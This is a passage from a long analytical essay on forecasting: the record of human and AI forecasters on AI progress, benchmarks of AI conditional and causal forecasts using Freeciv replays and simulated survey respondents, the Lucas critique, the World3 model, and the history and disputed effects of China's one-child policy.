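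Slow feedback is another difficulty. Developers can tune a system on thousands of questions that resolve this month, but they must wait ten years to score a ten-year forecast. They could instead test a model on past events that its training data do not cover, as the Financial Times did for interest rates from November 2024. For a 25-year test ending now, the model could not be trained on anything written after 2001. That would exclude most of the material that makes current models good, and a single later document left in the training data by mistake could reveal the answer.

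### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters of both kinds have a poor record on AI progress, which will shape the next few decades. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard in 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42.

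The second miss is more striking because the forecasters had seen the first. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. In 2000 a foundation offered a million dollars for each of these seven famous mathematical problems. In September, OpenAI's AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous of the seven. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in the language Lean, which independent mathematicians checked by computer the next day.

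The summer forecast of 5% is easy to understand. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved one Millennium Problem in about 26 years, a base rate of roughly 4% a year. A forecaster who started there and added a little for AI would have arrived at 5%. Starting from the base rate is usually good practice, and AI forecasters do it thoroughly, but it fails when the process that produced the past cases has been replaced.

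*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected, so it is broader evidence than two bad misses, which could be cherry-picked from hundreds of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd was more optimistic than most about AI's performance on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, and forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, but systems had reached 94% by September.

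Todd attributes part of his error to hedging between two trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was reasonable, but the faster trend continued.

The errors are not all in the same direction. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for 2025 from a group made up largely of junior AI professionals were mostly right about tests related to AI research. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked a scenario of very rapid progress that they had helped to write. They estimated that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised that estimate to 75%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that test scores exaggerate what AI can do in practice. At an 80%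 success rate, extrapolated test results imply task lengths 33 times what OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times what Google measured in its own.

Most forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd grants that they were right. Forecasters have been most wrong about what AI can do on problems with checkable answers, and more accurate so far about how fast it would change the economy.

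### Why the miss matters more at long range

A forecaster can usually treat technology as fixed over six months with little loss of accuracy, but over 25 years the error compounds. Suppose a capability doubles every six months and the forecaster expects it to double every year. The forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.4 after six months, 32 after five years, and about 1,000 after ten. The forecaster is wrong about the growth rate from the start, but this would be hard to detect in a contest that ended after six months.

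Technology also changes the odds of other events. For example, a country's main industry might have a 10% chance of collapsing within 25 years if technology develops slowly and a 50% chance if it develops fast. If the probability of fast development is 60%, the overall risk is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 34%. A forecaster who gives fast development only a 5% chance gets 12%. That forecaster may understand the industry perfectly and still be wrong by 22 percentage points, and will be wrong in the same direction about every other industry that depends on the same technology.

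The 25-year study largely avoided this problem because its questions about weapons concerned a technology from the 1940s, and the steps a state takes to acquire it had changed little. A similar panel asked in 1920 about the wars of the next 25 years would have seen no question about nuclear weapons. This is a practical example of Popper's argument about future knowledge. More computing power does not remove the problem, since AI forecasters made the same 5% estimate as people did.

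Sudden technical change is less likely to upset some forecasts, such as the number of workers in 2045, and the slow response of GDP suggests that even a sudden advance can take years to alter a society. For other forecasts, a forecaster could give one probability assuming slow technical change and another assuming fast change, and let readers judge how likely each scenario is. This would require good conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

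## Simulated people and replayed games: predicting what an intervention would do

A correct conditional forecast can mislead a government that needs a causal one, as in the example of curfews and riots. Alexander imagines asking in 2025 whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The right answer may be yes, because voters often punish the ruling party for a bad economy, and a bad economy often lasts into the following year. But a voter can't learn from that answer whether a Democratic victory would harm the economy.

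Some invented numbers show how far apart the two answers can be. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or sound on election day:

| Economy on election day | Chance that Democrats win | Risk of a bad 2027 if they win | Risk of a bad 2027 if they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 55% | 60% |
| Sound | 30% | 10% | 15% |

Someone who knows only the election result should put the risk of a bad 2027 at 43% if the Democrats win and 25% if they lose. Both conditional forecasts are correct. But in each row of the table, a Democratic win lowers the risk by five percentage points, so treating the 18-point gap between the forecasts as the effect of a win would get the direction wrong.

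Comparing outcomes within a row solves the problem, and experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Alexander that AI could do this on a large scale. Ten yes-or-no circumstances would give 1,024 rows, far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI. The method fails if the list omits something that affects both the election and the economy, or if it includes something the election changes, such as the 2027 budget, because holding that fixed hides part of the election's effect. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The experts thought that even AI's ordinary conditional forecasts were still worse than those of top superforecasters.

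*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives a real example. Its staff asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage, with and without an American law pausing the training of frontier models. Claude's forecast was 62% with the law and 8% without it. Its written reasoning was that Congress would pass such a law only after a severe shock, which would also make the damage more likely. FutureSearch now tells its forecaster to imagine advising the person who is about to decide, and to forecast the result of each option. The company limits the method to decisions that one person will make soon and can't easily reverse, and for which that person supplies the background. A foundation's grant decision meets these conditions, but most legislation doesn't. FutureSearch thinks the results match a great human adviser's, but it offers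 no scored test of this.

### Replaying a game with one change

To score a causal forecast, researchers have to know what would have happened without the intervention. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization* in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, trade, do research and fight. A researcher can save a game, change one thing, and let both versions continue. Repeating this with different random numbers shows how often each outcome occurs in each version. If a civilization ends up with more than 25 cities in 300 of 1,000 unchanged replays, and in 420 of 1,000 replays that start with extra gold, then the gold raises the probability by 12 percentage points.

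The institute published a pilot, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), in June 2026. The researchers gave nine models a written report on each game at turn 60, then either switched one civilization to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. When told about the change, all nine models improved their forecasts on average, but only slightly. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, did much worse. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.169 in ordinary games and 0.165 when the prompt mentioned a condition that changed nothing, but 0.360 when the prompt mentioned the switch to a republic. The model was clearly reacting to the news of the switch and not just to the word "if", but its reaction made its forecasts less accurate than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25.

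A larger study by Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), with the same main title, *ForecastBench-Sim*, followed in November. It used 24 models and replayed each of eight Freeciv games 1,000 times. The researchers tested conditional forecasts by revealing one fact about what happened after turn 60 and asking the same question again, rather than by editing the games as before. Where the fact made a real difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction between 86% and 94% of the time. But they moved their forecasts by the wrong amount so often that, on average, the new ones were no closer to the truth than the old ones. No model beat a baseline that ignored the fact and used the base rate from other games.

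The November study tested causal forecasts with a simulated epidemic in a region of 5,000 people. The models read a report on the first 20 days and predicted new infections if a quarter, half or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better. This is encouraging, though textbooks explain this kind of problem. In forecasts without a vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat the standard epidemic equations, which need only the information in the report.

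Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, tested interventions in Freeciv itself, using 475 simulated worlds and eleven models. Their edits changed such things as treasuries, research, city ownership and the attitudes of one civilization towards another. They scored the predicted effects with

capture = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the true effects).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that always predicts no effect scores 0. If an edit adds two cities and a model predicts it will add five, the error is three and the score is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5, which is worse than predicting no effect.

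Most models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but in the main test all eleven had negative capture scores, ranging from −0.65 to −0.08, with Claude Opus 5 scoring best. This was partly because the models overreacted to placebo edits, which had little or no effect on the game. They changed their forecasts about as much after these edits as after real ones.

Li and colleagues also gave one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, some tools and a manual that combined the game's rules with regularities from 447 other worlds. Its score rose from −0.60 to +0.13. Chance events in the game limit even an ideal forecaster to about 0.39. The model also almost stopped reacting to placebos. So it could reason about interventions once it knew how the game worked. Nobody has such a manual for a real society or can collect regularities from hundreds of others with the same rules.

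These tests may understate what AI can do today. The November study used the lowest reasoning settings where it could and left out the research programs that the best AI forecasters use. Stronger models have also appeared since Li and colleagues ran their tests. Freeciv is far simpler than any country, but at least one fault seen there, underestimating the chance of high outcomes, also appears with real data. In Freeciv forecasts made 150 turns ahead, 56% of outcomes exceeded a level that the models had given a 25% chance of being exceeded. When Lee and colleagues gave models American measles records from 1928 to 1962, the figure was 82% for forecasts made 20 weeks ahead. Greater capability may not fix this. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow at an accelerating rate and may suddenly stop.

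Forecasting models trained on numerical series err in the other direction. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) tested them on two physical systems whose controls the experimenters had set at random, and found that they predicted effects two to five times too small. The models' internal states often contained good information about the true effect that the forecasts did not use, and further training closed more than half of the gap. Scaling all AI forecasts of interventions by the same factor would therefore be a mistake.

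### A thousand people and their simulations

Another way to predict what an intervention would do is to simulate the people it would affect. A language model reads a description of someone and answers questions as that person would. In an early version, *Generative Agents* (2023), the characters lived in a virtual town called Smallville, and 100 human judges assessed how believable their answers were. To forecast a policy's effects, the answers also need to be accurate.

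Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested the accuracy of AI simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. They repeated these tasks two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answers twice, and a simulation shouldn't be expected to match a person's answers more closely than the person's own repeat answers do.

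The team has since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. Given a person's interview and their answers to other survey questions, the model chose the same answer as the person 72.8% of the time. The participants gave the same answers as before 79.5% of the time. Simulations given only someone's age, sex, race and similar facts matched people's answers 60.4% of the time, hardly better than the 59.3% from giving everyone the most common answer.

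The often-quoted figure of 85% comes from the original version of the study. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this means the predictions were 85% as accurate as people are when reproducing their own answers, not that 85% of the predictions were correct. In the current version of the study, predicting the most common answer for everyone would score about 75% on the same scale.

The simulated population was also distorted as a group:

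| | Simulated from demographics | Simulated from interview and surveys | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers (real = 1) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects (real = 1) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

Interviews roughly halved these distortions, but the simulated people were still too alike and their opinions matched their politics too closely. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports similar faults from a Pew Research Center study. The simulated respondents in that study exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal.

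Too little variety among simulated people matters most when an event depends on a minority. Suppose that people join a riot only if their anger is more than two standard deviations above the average, and that anger follows a normal distribution. In a city of a million, about 23,000 people would be that angry. A simulation that gets the average exactly right would still contain only about 11,000 such people if its standard deviation were 0.87 times the real one, and about 2,100 if it were 0.70 times.

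The simulations did worst on the economic games, where participants decided how much money to share or whether to trust a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29, about the same as predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). Participants' own choices differed by an average of 0.21 when they repeated the games. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that earned the most money. The two-hour interviews about participants' lives improved predictions of their survey answers but not of their choices in these games.

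### Predicting the results of experiments

Policymakers who can predict the average effect of a message or a payment may not need to predict how each person will respond. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, tested such predictions on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, which measured 476 effects on 105,165 participants in total. GPT-4 simulated people in the treatment and control groups, and the difference between their answers was the predicted effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as high as that of human forecasters' predictions. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of published results can't fully explain it.

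A high correlation means that the simulations rank effects well, but they can still get the sizes wrong. Suppose two leaflets would raise vaccination by one and two percentage points, and a simulation predicts five and ten. The ranking is correct, so a health department could use the simulation to choose the better leaflet, but it would overestimate the benefit fivefold when deciding whether either leaflet was worth the money. GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. So did the simulations of Park and colleagues, whose predicted effects were typically almost five times too large even though their correlation with the real effects was 0.92 across the five experiments.

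A policy's effect also depends on which other policies are in place and on whom it affects, and these interactions are harder to simulate. *The AI interviewer* cites a test in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions.

Survey experiments mostly measure what people say. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) covered 276 experiments on behaviour in real settings. It reported that the models' predictions were 78% accurate, though they did less well on questions of ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. This is perhaps the best sign that the method can work outside surveys, but it doesn't show what happens in situations unlike any a model has seen. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios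 from earlier research and found that the models' ratings then matched human ratings significantly less well.

More training helps with some of this. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments and improved their predictions for studies outside the training data. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes a more cautious approach, which keeps the randomised experiment on real people and adds simulated answers as extra measurements. The real participants' answers can then reveal errors in the simulation.

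### From a thousand people to a society

Researchers have begun to test policies on simulated people who interact with one another. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) lists simulations of a basic income among more than 10,000 agents, of campaigns against vaccine hesitancy, and of whole economies. Huxiu's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026) reports that investors value the simulation company Simile at $2 billion and its competitor Aaru at nearly $1 billion. It also reports that an academic project, MatrAIx, has built 8.3 billion personas, about one for every person alive.

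As with averaged forecasts, adding more personas cannot remove an error they all share. If the language model makes every persona five points too favourable to a policy, the estimate will be five points too high however many personas there are.

The gain over simpler methods can also be small. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that predicts how different groups will answer surveys. On questions held back from training, about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution. The figure was 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% when every group was given the national figures. The AI model correctly predicted which way a group would differ from others 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the statistical model.

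Letting simulated people interact does not necessarily improve predictions either. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) predicted the effects of real policy decisions using only information available beforehand, then checked the predictions against evidence collected afterwards. Asking one model to consider all the parties together consistently worked better than giving each party its own simulated agent, and examples of outcomes in earlier cases helped more than detailed profiles of the people involved. The paper also notes that networks of simulated agents tend to drift towards agreement where real people would keep disagreeing. The comparison used older models, so newer ones might make better use of separate agents.

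### The Lucas critique

Even a correct estimate of a policy's effect can become wrong once a government relies on it. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 about the statistical models that governments used to plan economic policy. Those models assumed that relationships in past data would hold under a new policy, but a new policy can change what people expect the government to do, and so change how they behave.

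A standard example is inflation and unemployment. Suppose firms hire more workers when prices rise faster than people expected, so that

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose that for years people expect inflation of 2%, actual inflation varies a little around that figure, and unemployment averages 5%. An economist who studies those years will correctly find that each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. A government that reads the study and aims for 6% inflation will expect unemployment to fall to 3%, and in the first year it may. Once people come to expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%, but inflation remains higher than before.

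The effect here was real, unlike in the election example, where the forecaster mistook a correlation for an effect. A randomised experiment during the years of low inflation would have found the same half point. The problem also differs from reflexivity, because people only have to notice what the government is doing and don't need to hear a forecast.

Economists usually address this problem by specifying what people want and working out how they would respond to new rules, rather than by extending past patterns. Simulated people seem well suited to this because a researcher can tell them about a policy that has never existed. In *LLM Economist* (2025), simulated workers respond to taxes that a simulated planner sets. How strongly they respond varies as the rates change, so the planner must keep recalculating the best rate. A model that assumed a fixed response based on past data would miss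 this variation.

So simulating individuals can avoid the mistake of holding behaviour fixed. But it fully escapes the critique only if the simulated people also change their behaviour as real people would, and there is little evidence that they do. The models learned about human behaviour from text people wrote under past policies. The interviews used by Park and colleagues record what people thought under present ones, and the resulting simulations did poorly on choices about money, the choices a tax reform depends on. *LLM Economist* also suggests that letting the simulated workers vote on their planners reduces the problem because the rules can then evolve with the economy. That may make the simulated government more realistic, but it doesn't show that the workers react to a tax as real workers would.

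Small policy changes are safer than large ones. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) draws on an earlier argument that the public will take a long time to notice a modest enough change in policy. Estimates from past data can then remain useful for a while. This favours feedback control, which makes limited corrections, over a plan to remake a society, which people would almost certainly notice.

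There is still little evidence from real policies. The field experiments tested real interventions, but usually on a limited scale. The policy study above is closer to what a government needs, but it tested only a few kinds of prediction. Companies offer less evidence. Huxiu reports that Aaru reproduced a complex survey for the accounting firm EY in a day, with closely matching results, but matching a survey that has already taken place is easier than predicting the effects of a policy nobody has tried. Huxiu also reports that Aaru wrongly predicted the 2024 American election and that the industry has no common standard for validation.

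Governments could produce better evidence by asking for simulated forecasts before they run a pilot scheme, then publishing how the forecasts compared with the results. The evidence would still be incomplete for the largest policies. A basic income pilot in one town shows how people respond to a payment they know may end, while prices and wages in the rest of the country stay much as they were. A permanent national scheme could change how people respond, as well as prices and wages across the country.

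## China's one-child policy: a population steered by a mathematical model

Modellers simulated whole societies long before language models could imitate individual people. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, used a computer model of the world to study how long economic growth could last. A few years later Song Jian, a Chinese missile scientist, used a much simpler model to argue that couples in his country should have only one child. China restricted most families to one or two children for the next 35 years. The policy was perhaps the largest attempt by any government to steer a society towards a calculated long-run target.

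### The world as stocks and flows

The 1972 model, World3, tracks population, industrial output, food, services, pollution and nonrenewable resources, according to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021). The team wrote the book for the Club of Rome, a think tank. Jay Forrester at MIT developed the model's method, system dynamics, which divides the world into stocks, such as the number of people or the ore left underground, and flows that fill or drain them, such as births and mining.

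Feedback loops connect the stocks. Factories make the machines for more factories, so industry grows exponentially, but it also uses up resources and adds pollution. Depletion and pollution eventually cut food production and raise death rates. Because these effects arrive late, population and industry can grow beyond what the land can support and then fall. The team ran the model under different assumptions and concluded that food, industrial output and finally population would decline during the twenty-first century if the world kept pursuing growth.

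*Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared four of the scenarios with what had happened since. In the two that fitted best, growth stops within about a decade, but only one ends in collapse, caused by pollution. The scenario with the mildest declines fitted worst, though the differences were rarely large.

Scenarios with very different endings can fit past data equally well because they share the same decades of growth. Suppose a resource would last 250 years at today's rate of use, but use grows by 3% a year. It will run out in about 72 years, or about 94 if there is twice as much of it. Unless scarcity has some effect beforehand, the two cases look identical for the first 72 years, so even fifty years of perfect data could not distinguish them.

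Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted World3's inputs to match the data more closely. Their version still collapses in the coming decade, with somewhat higher and later peaks. Because they fitted the model to the same years of growth, this is not an out-of-sample test, and a good fit to growth is weak evidence about the timing of a decline. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, point out that two of the most important quantities, remaining resources and long-lasting pollution, are hard to check against available data. The next ten or fifteen years will test World3 much better than the last fifty did, because they include the period when the model predicts collapse.

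### How control theory reached Beijing

In the spring of 1975 a Chinese delegation arrived unannounced at a Dutch university in Twente, and a young mathematician, Geert Jan Olsder, looked after one of the visitors, Song Jian. According to Waning's *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*, the two ran out of conversation and went for a beer, and Olsder described his group's research, inspired by the Club of Rome, on an imaginary island with no migration and the wrong mix of ages. The paper he co-wrote treats correcting that mix as a problem in control theory, the mathematics engineers use to guide machines. Freakonomics' *The Academic Origins of China's One Child Policy* quotes the paper's aim that the population should be "'steered' as quickly as possible to another, prescribed, final age profile" by choosing a suitable birth rate.

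Song was well placed to use the idea. According to a *Science* article excerpted in UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), he had trained in the Soviet Union in the control of machine systems, and his patron was Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser. Unlike most demographers, he also had access to fast military computers. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) that these resources and his self-confidence as an elite scientist allowed Song to adapt the Club of Rome's work "boldly and arbitrarily" and persuade China's leaders that one child for nearly every couple was the only solution.

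Ugo Bardi disputes the link to the Club of Rome in *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* (2022). Greenhalgh emphasizes a 1978 control-theory congress in Helsinki, but Bardi found neither Song's name nor any presentation dedicated to population growth in its proceedings. Song probably did attend, since Olsder remembers meeting him there. Bardi also points out, correctly, that the chart Song published is a plain extrapolation of population, with none of World3's resources or pollution. Song and the Europeans did demonstrably share the idea of the birth rate as a control that a planner can set.

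It is also uncertain how much Song's work changed the decision. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, write that the leadership was already considering a one-child limit in 1978, and that Chen Muhua, the official in charge of stricter birth limits, pushed hard for it. White (2016), in *China's Population Policy in Historical Context*, traces the policy back to 1957, when Mao suggested planning births in the same way as material production. But White says the scientists convinced Deng Xiaoping, China's leader from 1978, that the limit was absolutely necessary. Olsder believes the policy would have come without him, perhaps in a slightly different form. Most plausibly, leaders already wanted fewer births, and Song's figures helped to turn this wish into a strict rule and made the rule harder to oppose.

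### The arithmetic of one child

Song and his colleagues published several projections. *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind, 2017) cites one from 1980 in which China's population passes 3 billion by 2050 if women keep having three children each. Another, which Song made with the economist Tian Xueyuan, put the population above 4.2 billion by 2080. The group also proposed a target of 700 million or less for about 2080, which they claimed was the best population for China. The country had nearly a billion people when they proposed it.

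A cohort projection works by moving each age group forward and adding the births. Imagine a country with 500 million people under 25, 300 million aged 25 to 49, and 200 million aged 50 to 74, which is roughly how young China was in 1980. In each step of 25 years, the youngest group grows up and has all its children, the middle group moves into the oldest, and the oldest group dies. Half of the young are women. If each has three children, 500 million young people produce 750 million babies, and the population after one step is 750 + 500 + 300 = 1,550 million. Repeating the step gives these totals, in millions:

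| Children per woman | Start | 25 years | 50 years | 75 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1,000 | 1,550 | 2,375 | 3,563 | 5,344 |
| Two | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| One | 1,000 | 1,050 | 875 | 438 | 219 |
| One for 25 years, then two | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,000 | 750 | 750 |

With two children per woman, each couple only replaces itself, but the population still grows by half because the young outnumber the old at the start, an effect demographers call momentum. A two-child limit would therefore not bring the population to 700 million within a century. If couples have one child each for a generation and then return to two, the population comes close to that target, and the policy's architects expected to replace the one-child limit after about thirty years.

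Song's version used finer age groups and realistic death rates, but the principle is the same, and Bardi notes that pencil and paper would have been enough. Using computers may have increased trust in the results more than it improved their accuracy.

### What the calculation left out

The three-child projection correctly calculated what would happen if women had three children each, but that condition no longer held. Whyte and colleagues show that Chinese women had close to six children each in 1970 but only 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade. In the cities, the figure was already about 1.5. China Daily's *Song Jian* (2008), an admiring profile, credits Song with discovering in 1977 that the population had grown by an average of 2.5% a year over ten years, but that average conceals a drop to 1.57% by 1975. Yi Fuxian, a long-standing critic of the policy, argued in the Taipei Times (2023)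 that the population would have peaked at about 1.6 billion even without any limits.

Comparing one child with three also left out the most serious alternative. In 1979, Liang Zhongtang, an early opponent of the policy, proposed that couples have two children, but marry late and wait longer between births. Delay reduces births even if families end up the same size. If the average age of mothers at birth rises by three years over a decade, about 30% fewer babies are born in that decade. The government wanted no more than 1.2 billion people in 2000, and John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh calculated in 1985 that Liang's plan could have met this target without a one-child rule.

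The calculations showed the population ageing, but the goal was only a total population size, so it did not force planners to consider this. In the last row of the table, after fifty years, half of the population is over 50, and people over 50 outnumber those aged 25 to 49 by two to one. In Olsder's earlier problem, the goal was a particular age profile, which would have forced a planner to consider ageing.

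The calculation also left out how families would behave. It needed only a number of births per woman, so the result was the same whether couples accepted that number, hid their children or made sure that their only child was a boy. In the countryside, couples relied mainly on a son for security in old age, because daughters usually married out of the village and then owed their first duty to their husbands' parents.

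### Coercion, and little further fall at first

China was already forcing down births in the 1970s. Its "later, longer, fewer" campaign demanded late marriage, gaps of at least four years between births, and no more than two children in cities or three in the countryside. Officials kept records of women's menstrual cycles and pressed those with unapproved pregnancies to have abortions. Whyte and colleagues argue that this coercion was the main cause of the large fall in fertility during the 1970s, which made up at least 70% of the total decline from 1970 to the time they wrote.

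The one-child policy was harsher and at first achieved less. In 1983 alone, doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations. White describes officials forcing women onto trucks and taking them for operations, and villagers who fled, bribed or attacked officials, or killed newborn girls. Faced with this resistance, the government allowed most rural couples in 1984 to have a second child if the first was a girl. Fertility dropped in 1980, rebounded, and then fluctuated for most of the decade.

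The government itself caused part of the rebound. A new marriage law in 1980 made it easier to marry young, and the average age at first marriage fell by about two years. Earlier marriages brought first births forward, and without the change fertility between 1981 and 1986 would have been at least 15% lower. Goodkind suggests that the authorities thought late marriage no longer mattered once each couple could have only one child.

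Fertility began a lasting decline in the late 1980s. By then local party secretaries were responsible for enforcing the policy, and a secretary who missed the birth target could lose a promotion even if the local economy was doing well. Fertility fell below the replacement level of about 2.1 births per woman around 1990 and reached roughly 1.5 in the mid-1990s.

About 105 or 106 boys are naturally born for every 100 girls, but China's recorded ratio reached about 118 from 2002 to 2008, as parents used ultrasound and abortion to choose sons. Some of the missing girls were alive but unregistered. An essay from the Hoover Institution reports a United Nations estimate that the 2010 census may have missed well over a quarter of girls under 15. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* (2026) reports that the whole population now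 has 104 men for every 100 women, and that 22.9% of people are 60 or older.

The government announced a two-child limit for everyone in 2015, raised it to three in 2021, and then dropped the penalties for exceeding it, but births kept falling. BOFIT's *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026) puts births at 14.7 million in 2019, and by 2025 they had fallen to 7.92 million. Caixin Global's *China's population decline accelerates as births hit modern era low in 2025* (2026) reports 11.31 million deaths in 2025. The population fell by 3.39 million that year to 1.405 billion, its fourth annual decline in a row. Fortune's *China birth rate hits lowest since 1949 in blow to baby drive* (2026) attributes part of the fall in births to the one-child policy, because the girls it prevented from being born would now be old enough to have children.

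### The dispute over 400 million births

Chinese officials long claimed that the one-child policy had prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced the figure to a government study from the late 1990s, which drew a straight line through China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998. The gap between the line and the actual rate came to 338 million births. Officials later raised this to 400 million and moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, so the policy got credit for the campaign that preceded it.

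The line was a poor estimate of what would have happened without the policy. It gave 28.4 births per thousand people in 1998, but the average was 22.0 in 16 countries that had started with similar birth rates and had no compulsory limits. China's economy also grew much faster than theirs, and prosperity usually brings smaller families. Whyte and colleagues therefore call the 400 million figure "entirely bogus" and attribute most of the fertility decline after 1980 to economic development. They point out that China's East Asian neighbours reached very low fertility through economic growth and voluntary family planning.

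Goodkind noticed that these critics had never used their 16 countries to produce an estimate of their own, so he calculated one. If China's fertility had followed the average of those countries, its population in 2015 would have been 520 million larger, and he attributed about 400 million of this to the years of the one-child policy. Using Vietnam instead, which had a milder two-child limit, he got 360 million for the whole period since 1970.

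Most of the effect could come after 1980, even though most of the fall in fertility came before, because the one-child policy lasted 35 years and the 1970s campaign only ten. Between 1990 and 2015, Chinese women had on average 0.7 fewer children than women in the comparison countries. Fewer girls born in 1985 also meant fewer women having children in 2010.

The disagreement is about what Chinese fertility would have been after 1980 without the one-child rule. Goodkind thinks it would have risen towards the level of the other countries, because the break-up of collective farms was weakening the old controls. His figures imply that China would have had about 1.47 billion people in 2000 without the rule, close to the 1.5 billion that party leaders had warned of in 1980. The actual population in 2000 was about 1.25 billion, and it would have been about 1.33 billion if it had kept growing at its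 1975 rate.

His best evidence is how poor China was when its fertility became very low. Income per head was $2,880 when fertility fell to 1.5 children per woman. At the same point, Thailand's income per head was more than three times as high, and Taiwan's exceeded $27,000. Prosperity alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall in China's fertility in the 1990s. But after allowing for the 1970s campaign, his method attributes any remaining difference from the comparison countries to the policy, including anything due to China's unusually fast growth and urbanisation.

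China ran something like a trial in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province that kept a two-child limit with late marriage. Opponents of the one-child rule pointed to Yicheng's low birth rate as proof that the stricter limit was unnecessary. Goodkind answers that the county's birth rate had been below the provincial average since the 1940s, and that enforcement there was also highly coercive. Yicheng was a single county that officials chose because someone lobbied for it, so its results cannot replace those of a randomised experiment.

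The argument became so bitter that some scholars wanted the journal to withdraw Goodkind's paper, according to *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar* (Hvistendahl, 2017). Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018) later published a critical comment in the same journal. The official figure came from a bad method, but a total of several hundred million for all of China's birth limits since 1970 is defensible. Nobody has shown convincingly how much of that total the one-child rule caused. Fertility fell further after the limits ended, to 1.1 by 2024, which shows that families can now stay very small without compulsion, but they might not have done so in 1995.

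### Forecast, goal or correction

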